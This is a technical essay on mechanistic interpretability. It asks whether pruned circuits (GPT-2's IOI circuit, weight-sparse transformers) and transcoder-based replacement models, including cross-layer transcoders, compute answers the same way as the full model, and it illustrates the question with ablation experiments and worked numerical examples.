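In IOI, though, much of the backup group isn't silent. Its direct contribution in the intact model was already 0.57. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. These heads do part of the copying all the time, so they belong in the circuit on either view, and leaving them out of the naïve circuit was a mistake. Head 10.2 is closer to a real backup, because its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are gone. But its small effect in the intact model doesn't prove that it is idle there. If Ahmad and colleagues are right,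 a component can appear silent because its own contribution and its response to other components nearly cancel, and an account of how the model normally runs would have to include both.

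## When activations inside the circuit differ from the full model's

A circuit may contain every component the model uses, including backups, and still use them differently when a test ablates the rest of the network. The fourth premise of the inference from outputs to mechanism is that the circuit uses them in the same way. Ablation replaces part of the retained components' input, so their activations will almost always differ somewhat from those in the full model. Researchers therefore need to separate harmless differences from those that mean the circuit reaches its answer through different steps than the model.

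### Comparing the two runs

To compare activations, a researcher runs the same prompt through the full model and the circuit and records each retained component's activation in both. Suppose a head writes (3, 4) in the full model. If it writes (0.6, 0.8) in the circuit, the direction is the same but the size has fallen from 5 to 1. If it writes (4, −3), the size is the same but the vectors are at right angles, so a later component that reads along the original direction gets nothing from this head. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so its value relative to (3, 4) is 1 for (0.6, 0.8), 0 for (4, −3) and −1 for (−3, −4).

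A single neuron's activation is one number, so its direction is its sign. Attention patterns need a separate comparison, because a head can output nearly the same vector after attending to different words.

None of these measures shows whether a component still responds to the input in the same way, which takes several prompts. Suppose a neuron distinguishes plural from singular nouns, and two circuits change its activations as follows:

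| | Plural noun | Singular noun | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Circuit A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Circuit B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In circuit A, both of the neuron's activations differ from those in the full model, and one has the opposite sign, but the neuron still separates the nouns as well as it does in the full model. In circuit B, the neuron no longer separates the nouns, even though its mean activation exactly matches the full model's.

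Averages over a whole network can hide a reversal in a circuit's behavior. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons but left the weights of its attention heads unchanged, including all 26 heads in the IOI circuit. The name movers' direct contribution to the logit difference went from +3.576 to −1.102 because they now attended to the wrong name. In head 9.6, 5% of attention went to the right name and 65% to the wrong, repeated one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 17.7% of prompts, down from 94.8%. Yet the average cosine similarity between the pruned and original models' hidden states was 0.856, and the heads spread their attention about as widely as before.

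The name movers apparently still copied whatever they attended to, but the signals that determine where they attend had changed. Removing 30% of the attention heads at random had a similar but weaker effect: the name movers' contribution fell to −8.9% of its normal value. Since the two experiments removed different kinds of component, the common cause is probably damage to the name movers' inputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka blame the loss of the largest MLP neurons, but this doesn't fit their stated procedure, which removes the neurons with the smallest input weights.

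The damage in this case was easy to notice because the answers were wrong. A circuit search keeps only subgraphs that give good answers, so a similar change inside a circuit can go unnoticed.

### A replication with weight-sparse models

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, in which most weights are zero, suit this comparison because researchers can often tell what a single node responds to. In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated their work with models trained on simple English stories, then compared the pruned circuits with the unpruned models node by node.

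The replication used three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model reads a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". In a simplified IOI task, it completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name, here "him". In the punctuation task, it chooses between a question mark and a full stop. The original result replicated on the first two tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

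In one pronoun circuit, the attention nodes all belong to a single head. In the unpruned model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. If a sentence has eight tokens and the value at the name is 8, a head that attends only to the name passes on 8, while one that attends equally to every token passes on about 1. The weaker signal still carries the person's gender. A description of the model based on this circuit would omit the step in which the head attends to the name.

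Other nodes seemed to change their meaning:

| Task | Activation in the unpruned model | Activation in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified IOI | Positive on male names | Negative on female names |
| Simplified IOI | At the last token, unrelated to the first name | At the last token, positive only if the first name is female |
| Punctuation | At the last token, unrelated to whether the sentence is a question | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere |

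The change in the top row may be less serious than it looks. If the node's values are 2 for male names and 0 for female names in the full model, and 0 and −2 in the circuit, the node separates the genders equally well in both. Removing a component that responds equally to all names would cause this kind of shift.

A shift can't explain the other two rows, because those nodes carry information in the circuit that they lack in the full model. The same information may reach those nodes in the full model, where another input cancels it. If so, the search removed that input and created a useful signal that the full model never had at those nodes.

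The researcher also tried pruning for a behaviour the model doesn't have, a nonsense version of the pronoun task in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The real behaviour was easier to find, needing only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Still, pruning found a small circuit for a behaviour the model lacks, so a circuit's small size is weak evidence that the model uses it. The model does represent gender, so the search only had to connect this information to new outputs.

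Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar control on vision transformers that classify images. Zhang searched for circuits that assign images of one class to an unrelated class. These circuits used 19% of the nodes and reached 92.9% accuracy on new images. With random labels, which have no rule to learn, accuracy was 52.5%, so the 92.9% reflects a real rule, though the full model doesn't follow it.

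Both controls used labels supplied by the researcher. Zhang's main experiments instead reward a circuit for matching the model's own decisions, right or wrong. This objective does not favour circuits that learn a different behaviour or correct the model's mistakes, but a circuit could still reach the model's decisions through a different computation.

### One hundred runs of the same search

The replication's most important result concerns new prompts. During pruning, every prompt in the simplified IOI task contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, the second-name rule is always wrong. The unpruned model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't be relying mainly on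 the second name.

The researcher repeated the search 100 times with different starting masks and orders of the training data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the required loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as a circuit following the second-name rule would, while others did well on those prompts. The same search on the same model had produced circuits that follow opposite rules, and their scores on the original prompts weren't enough to tell them apart.

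This is harder to dismiss than a change in one node's activation, because the circuit gives the wrong answer where the model gives the right one. The second-name rule may still be part of the full model rather than an artifact of the search. If other influences in the model usually override it, the circuits are incomplete. All the runs also used the same tuned settings, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

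The results are less direct evidence against the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because those circuits replaced removed nodes with averages. The replication used zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. On this view, the mistake was to treat a smaller circuit with the same loss as a better explanation, and the training method that makes the models sparse could still be sound.

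### How layer normalisation amplifies what remains

Part of the reason such small circuits score well is that layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the full model's stream has a norm of 10 and its component towards the right answer is 2. After normalisation, that component is 2/10 = 0.2. Pruning removes half of the useful component and most of everything else, so the circuit has a component of 1 in a stream of norm 2. After normalisation, the component is 1/2 = 0.5. The circuit writes half as much towards the right answer, but the logits receive two and a half times as much. (The example leaves out the subtraction of the mean and a constant factor.)

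A few components can therefore produce a signal as strong as the full model's, even though the other components' contributions are missing. Researchers can prevent this by freezing the divisors, which means saving them from the full model's run on the same prompt and using them in the circuit. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 1/10 = 0.1, half its normal strength.

In the replication, the stream entering the final normalisation was smaller in the pruned models than in the originals. Freezing the divisors during the search led to much larger circuits at the same loss, so amplification had helped the smaller circuits reach that loss. On same-gender prompts, circuits found with frozen divisors did better than ordinary ones in the larger model but worse in the smaller model. The smaller model's result surprised the researcher, who suggested that the tuned settings may have been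 lucky for one model and unlucky for the other. Freezing the divisors stops a circuit from improving its score through this amplification, but it doesn't ensure that the circuit follows the full model's rule.

Zhang measured the same effect in vision transformers by finding circuits without frozen divisors, then freezing the divisors. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points for circuits from an ordinary model, 19.2 points for those from a model with 70% of its weights removed and 11.3 points for those from a model with 90% removed. Amplification therefore inflates the accuracy of some models' circuits more than others', which can distort comparisons of circuit size.

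Freezing the divisors throughout the search caused a different problem. The values that replace removed components sometimes made the stream much larger than in the full model, and dividing it by the smaller saved number caused a numerical overflow. Nine circuits collapsed to no nodes at all. Zhang therefore divides by the larger of the two scales,

$$\max(s_{\text{full}},\, s_{\text{circuit}})$$

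which prevents amplification but still lets normalisation shrink a stream that has grown. In the numerical example, the divisor is 10, as with freezing. If the circuit's stream had a norm of 20, the divisor would be 20.

Applying this limit affected one of Zhang's comparisons. With the limit, circuits from a model with 70% of its weights removed were larger than those from the ordinary model by 0.77% of all nodes. Without it, they were 0.18% smaller, a difference within sampling error.

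A saved divisor also carries a little information that the circuit didn't compute, because it reflects what the removed components wrote on the current prompt. A circuit that fails without saved divisors therefore still relies on the rest of the model, though only through one number per token at each normalisation.

### OpenAI's case for mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing. One of its conditions is that swapping two activation values of a node shouldn't affect performance if the explanation gives them the same meaning. To see how far their circuits met this condition, they restricted each node to two values, in effect "on" and "off". This often preserved performance, but not on every task. Some nodes need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

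One defense of mean ablation as a way to test circuits is that the unusual activations it can create matter only if the circuit depends on nodes that were excluded as irrelevant. Even then, the argument goes, these activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

This argument is good for a circuit chosen in advance but weaker for one found by search. A search considers a vast number of combinations and keeps those that score well, including rare ones in which the replacement values happen to help. The nonsense circuit is an extreme example of such selection, although its search used zeros as the replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and similar studies of necessity don't settle the matter either, because a model can need a component that works differently in the circuit.

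One of OpenAI's own checks has the same limit. Gao and colleagues ablated the nodes in each circuit while the rest of the model ran normally, and performance collapsed. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but not that they do the same job in the isolated circuit as in the full model. The pronoun head that loses its attention pattern in the circuit might well pass this check.

Two other checks are more informative because they change the model to match a specific claim about how it works. In the circuit for closing strings, the final token's query appears to be the same whatever the text. When Gao and colleagues held it constant across their training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. Treating the query as a constant is therefore a good approximation.

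The circuit for counting brackets required a larger simplification. In the model, attention layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to the same entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues left out layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To justify this, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's, which raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. Layer 3 therefore mostly repeats layer 2's signal in that entry.

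They warn that rescaling can hide computation the description leaves out, so each use of it needs a check like this. Their pruning method also fits a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits, which can compensate for a signal that is too strong or too weak, whatever the cause. They say it is unclear whether this fit is justified in general.

The paper's best evidence about activations comes from long lists on which the bracket-counting model makes mistakes. The unpruned model's mistakes closely follow the size of the nesting-depth signal, which links the signal in the circuit to the same signal in the full model.

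### Six explanations for a difference

When a component's activation differs in the circuit, the difference alone rarely shows why. These experiments can separate the main explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing input | Restore the normal output of one removed component at a time | One component's output, from the current prompt and no other, brings the activation back |
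| A lost constant offset | Add the same fixed vector to the component's input on every prompt | The activation returns to normal on all prompts |
| Rescaling | Hold the layer-norm divisors at their full-model values | Most of the difference disappears |
| Self-repair | Ablate one removed component in the otherwise intact model, then repeat with the retained component held at its normal output | The retained component offsets some of the damage, and holding it fixed makes the damage worse |
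| A new mechanism created by pruning | Use prompts on which the model's steps and the circuit's steps predict different answers | The model follows one prediction and the circuit the other |
| Variation the task ignores | Copy the component's activation from the circuit into the full model, and the reverse | Neither answer changes, even on varied prompts |

Several of these can be true at once. The pronoun head attends equally to every token because it has lost its query and key inputs. This weakens its signal, and layer normalisation can then amplify what is left. Together, these changes mean the circuit finds the person's gender in a different way from the full model. A researcher who tested only for rescaling would find some evidence of it but miss the lost inputs that caused it.

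A missing input would fit the behavior of the reversed name movers in GPT-2, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't restore the removed neurons to confirm it. Zhang ran a restoration test on a vision transformer that had lost 70% of its weights. For each image class, Zhang restored weights inside the circuit that the original model used for that class. These made up about 4% of the weights in the model's layers, but restoring them undid 93% of the damage to the class's log probability. Restoring a similar number elsewhere undid at most 42%. The test measured the model's answer and not its activations, but it shows that restoration can locate what a computation is missing.

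The circuit may have **lost a constant offset**. This is likely under zero ablation, which removes a node's average activation along with its variation. There is a hint of this in the replication, where every circuit examined contained few of the 20 nodes whose individual ablation raised the model's loss most. Many of the missing nodes were active on most text and had no clear meaning. The researcher suspected that they keep other activations in their normal range, as a constant would. To test this, one could replace each missing node's activation with its average and check whether the circuit's activations return to normal.

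In the Greater-Than task, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 9.1 had a larger measured effect after they pruned other attention heads. They interpreted this as self-repair, meaning that the head compensated for the pruned ones. But they didn't test this by holding the head at its normal output and checking whether performance fell further. The head's effect could also have grown because pruning removed heads that had opposed it.

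**A new mechanism.** Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which this happens. One of its units computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network classifies an input as A if its units' total output is positive. Its two ordinary inputs for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). This unit outputs 0 on both, so the positive total comes from other units. The experimenter takes a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the average difference between the classes, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5 and all the others output 0. The network classifies the result as A, as expected, but only because of a unit that outputs 0 on every ordinary input.

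Liu and Chen's test forces later neurons back into their normal range. It flagged 80–94% of the answers that depended on a planted pathway when the pathway's neurons were out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was abnormal. Moving the activations towards combinations seen on real prompts improved detection in some cases, but did no better than chance on one task in a Qwen model. There could therefore still be a new mechanism even if the test flags nothing. Prompts on which the new and original mechanisms give different answers are a better test, if researchers can think of any.

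### Whether a difference matters if the answer stays the same

Some differences make no difference to anything that follows. Grant and colleagues describe a change $v$ to an activation $h$ as harmless to a later weight matrix $W$ if

$$W(h + v) = Wh$$

Activations in a circuit can differ from the full model's without affecting the next step. If that step only adds two numbers, changing (2, 3) to (3, 2) makes no difference. If it depends only on whether a number is positive, neither does changing 3 to 0.3. A claim that a head passes information to later layers about whether a noun is plural would still hold after either kind of change. Since ablation alters the input to nearly every retained component, requiring identical activations would rule out almost all circuits, including useful ones.

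Some evidence also suggests that unwanted pathways are uncommon in ordinary models. Liu and Chen used optimisation to search for interventions that change the answer in an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, excluding two of the directions most likely to carry the real signal. None of the 2,232 successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The search had apparently found other parts of the real signal, though here too the test can miss abnormal combinations.

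The opposing argument is that an unchanged answer has usually been shown only for the prompts someone tested. Grant and colleagues extend their example to show how a change can go unnoticed. In the extended version, the normally silent unit also adds to the score for a class C, as does a signal from the context. With the unit at 0.5, the network still answers "A" when the context signal is below 0.75, but answers "C" when it is above that. On ordinary inputs, the network would answer "C" only if the signal exceeded 1.25. An experimenter who tested only weak context signals would see no problem. The same thing happened in a trained model with the pronoun circuits, which seemed to work until the two names had the same gender.

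Some claims would be wrong even if the circuit's outputs matched the full model's on every possible input. For example, replacing (2, 3) with (3, 2) changes both numbers but not their sum, so it invalidates a claim about either number but not a claim about the sum. Grant and colleagues therefore say that whether a difference is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

A difference in the size of an activation, or in a direction that later components ignore, doesn't count against a circuit if swapping activations between the circuit and the full model leaves the answers unchanged on varied prompts. A different attention pattern does count against it if the explanation depends on where the head attends. So does a node that carries information in the circuit but not in the full model. The pronoun circuit with uniform attention is therefore the wrong account of how the model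 finds the name, even if it predicts the pronoun well.

This is less of a problem for the hand-built IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues based their description of the name movers on where those heads attend in the full model. The circuit's 87% score still depends on what happens after ablation, so it supports that description only if the heads also attend to the right name when the rest of the model is ablated.

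## Replacement models built from trained sparse layers

The circuits discussed so far keep some of a model's own components and ablate the rest. A replacement model instead swaps the model's MLPs for new layers that people can interpret more easily, and leaves the rest of the network in place. Researchers train these layers to closely match what the MLPs write to the residual stream, but the training doesn't require the layers to compute it in the same way.

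### Transcoders

Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, approximate an MLP with a much wider layer in which few units are active at once. If $x$ is the MLP's input, this transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

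Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one learned feature. The feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, determines when it is active. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, is what it writes. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, \|z(x)\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalises a poor match with the MLP. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

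Transcoders make it easy to see how features in earlier layers affect features in later ones. At a single token, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If those vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0), the dot product is 2, so an activation of 1.5 contributes 3. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so researchers can compute the dot product from the weights alone.

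Dunefsky and colleagues note that MLP0 features tend to respond to single tokens, which fits the view of MLP0 as an extension of the embedding. For example, one MLP0 feature in GPT-2 small responds most strongly to tokens that end Eastern European surnames, such as "kowski" and "chenko".

Sparse autoencoders also learn features, but they only re-express a layer's activations. If their features are understandable and add up to the activation, they validly describe what it contains. Olah thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved to transcoders, which model a computation and can therefore get the right output by the wrong method. But a transcoder has to match the model after every MLP, not just at the end, which leaves less room for a different method.

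### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic uses, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

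where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$.

Models often amplify the same signal in layer after layer. Per-layer transcoders represent every repetition as a new feature, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the signal once. In an 18-layer research model, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

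When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in this model with their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match may be better on easier text. Still, errors in one layer change the input to the next and accumulate.

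To explain a particular answer, they therefore build a local replacement model for that one prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, layer-norm divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT, and freeze the attention patterns and divisors at their saved values.
3. At every layer and token, add a fixed vector equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the CLT's estimate of it.

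The vector in the last step is called an error term. If the MLP writes (4, 1) and the CLT writes (3, 1.5), the error term is (1, −0.5). With the error term added, the layer writes exactly what the MLP wrote, so every later activation and the final logits match too.

This match is not evidence that the CLT is right, because the error terms would make even a CLT with random weights match. Ameisen and colleagues say that the local replacement model may use different mechanisms from the full model. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point. For example, $2x - 1$ has the same value and slope as $x^2$ at $x = 1$, but at $x = 3$ it gives 5 instead of 9.

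Freezing the attention patterns and normalization divisors makes the remaining interactions linear. Each feature's value before the activation function is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, then prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

An attribution graph shows what information attention moves but not why the model attends where it does. For example, the model should continue "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting the same word at the end, but not that a head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". A graph of an IOI prompt would have the same gap, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

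### Perturbation tests against the original model

Because the outputs match by construction, researchers have to test the mechanism by intervening on the original model. If the graph shows one feature exciting another, suppressing the first should weaken the second.

Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. They warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

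Such case studies are less demanding tests than they look. The researchers usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. With attention frozen, a direct link between two features is a fixed linear effect, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm it. If feature A excites feature B and B excites feature C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, and only the effect on C is a real test.

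They therefore also ran broader tests. In one, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at predicting which features strongly affect which others. But the comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graphs correctly predict if one feature excites or inhibits another.

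In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the original model's activations change by (10, 0) and the replacement's by (8, 6), the cosine is 80/100 = 0.8 and the squared error is (4 + 36)/100 = 0.4. The replacement's change is the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction.

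The discrepancy grows over further layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but the size can become very inaccurate, perhaps because the frozen divisors can't respond to the change. Per-layer transcoders had cosine scores similar to those of CLTs. Their squared error was lower than that of CLTs one layer later, but for the largest per-layer transcoders it then grew slightly faster.

Larger CLTs reconstruct MLP outputs better, but they did no better on these tests. There were signs that their directions were slightly worse and their errors in size larger. Better reconstruction is therefore not reliable evidence of a better mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but have substantial room for improvement.

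### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah built a toy example in which a transcoder learns something that the original model doesn't do. The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each number in the training lists is either zero or drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists learns almost exactly these neurons.

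Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear 5% of the time. The model has no special treatment for $p$, but the transcoder learned a feature of the form

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(k\, p \cdot x - b)$$

which recognises $p$ and writes $p$. The features that normally handle the first three numbers shifted so that they are inactive on this input.

When $k = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product $p \cdot x$ is 3 on the input $p$, so the feature has an activation of 1 and correctly writes (1, 1, 1). A faithful transcoder would need three active features, so the sparsity penalty favours the memorised feature. If the first number changes to 0.8, the model returns (0.8, 1, 1). The dot product is then 2.8, so the memorised feature writes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), and if no other feature is active, the transcoder gets the last two numbers wrong.

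Memorisation increased with the product of the repeated input's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Text collections also contain repeated passages, such as software licences. A feature that recognises one of these passages isn't necessarily a mistake, because the language model may have memorised it too. Researchers have to look at the original model to find out whether it did.

### Matching the Jacobian

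The error on the changed input suggests a remedy. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near $p$, the Jacobians for the first three numbers in the example are

$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The transcoder and the model produce identical outputs at $p$, but each of the model's outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the transcoder's three outputs depends on all three inputs.

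Olah adds a penalty on the sum of squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 here. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be very expensive, so the method uses random vectors $v$. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\|J_{\text{model}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{model}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2$$

and each term on the right takes little computation. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly off.

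A transcoder can satisfy this penalty artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to a sparsity penalty based on activation size, but their steep slopes change the Jacobian a lot. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features reduces this problem.

A perfect match may not be desirable. Olah expects real models to spread one feature over perhaps ten neurons that also help represent other things. The Jacobian would then contain one large effect from the active feature and nine small ones from the rest, and a good explanation should leave out the small ones. It is unclear how close the match should be. Olah presents this as preliminary. The argument also concerns single layers, so it doesn't carry over directly to CLT features that write to many layers.

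### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

CLTs can also leave out an entire step of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a hand-built model with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. The model checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, which in logical notation is ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$). Its first MLP compares the pairs:

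$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second MLP combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e + f$ | $g + h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both MLPs' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Its eight active features, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and the other four detected pairs whose members were equal. These features used their decoders for the second layer to write the value of $i$ directly.

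A graph of this CLT would show the inputs causing $i$ without involving $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. In the model, however, $i$ depends entirely on those four values, and the model no longer gets the right answer when the connection between the two MLPs is cut. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same inputs did find the second step.

One layer can replace two here on all 16 inputs, using four expressions that add up to $i$. The first, $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, is 1 for the input in the table's top row and 0 for the other 15. The other three are similar and cover the remaining inputs for which the answer is yes. On an input outside the 16, such as $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 0$, the model gives $i = 1$ but the four expressions add up to 0.

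### Why the training favours shortcuts

Ameisen and colleagues use a sparsity penalty that charges each feature

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec}}\|\, a\big)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant and $W_{\text{dec}}$ is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. With $a$, $c$ and $\lambda$ all equal to 1, the feature costs $\tanh 2 = 0.96$, while four separate features that each write to one layer would cost $4 \tanh 1 = 3.05$.

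Once an early feature is active, writing to later layers adds very little to the sparsity penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer increases it substantially. Some CLTs instead keep a fixed number of the most active features, so extra decoders add no penalty. If an early feature can predict a later result directly, training does little to encourage including the intermediate step.

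One proposed remedy is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Another is to penalise each layer's decoder separately. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, summing the separate decoder lengths had little effect on how active features were distributed across layers. This isn't surprising if the sum stays inside the tanh, which levels off at 1. In the example, the penalty would rise only from 0.96 to 1.00.

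### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in early layers. The paper that introduced the XOR model also compares CLTs and per-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 small in otherwise matching ways. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

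They also drew attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Google's Gemma-2-2B. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the output. With a CLT, nearly all the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1. This comparison is less well controlled, since different groups trained the per-layer transcoders and the CLT.

Neither result proves that the CLTs skip steps. A CLT is supposed to represent a signal once, where it first appears, so even a faithful CLT should attribute more to early layers. The pattern also isn't universal. In a review of attribution graphs, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues describe training runs in which the number of active features generally rose with depth and fell sharply only in the last few layers.

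Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it is hard to tell a useful simplification from a skipped step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1, making the graph much easier to read. But in the per-layer version, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement, so if the model works that way, the CLT is unfaithful.

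The most detailed comparison uses the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer transcoders had features for words about selling and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised text. The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features, and most of its graph led directly back to layers 0 and 1, as if the model had memorised the whole passage.

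### Whether a skipped step matters

Some researchers care about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. On this view, a shallow account that always predicts the model's behaviour is good enough, and the XOR experiment is incomplete because it tested only the 16 training inputs. A test with other numbers, like the one above, would be more convincing.

The researchers reply that equal outputs on every input still wouldn't guarantee equal steps. A more practical answer is that the CLT already makes a wrong prediction on an ordinary input if someone intervenes in the model. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting $e$ to 0 makes $i$ fall from 1 to 0 in the model. The CLT has no path from $e$ to $i$, so its graph predicts no change. The skipped step is also what someone would look for to tell whether a model works out an answer or recalls it.

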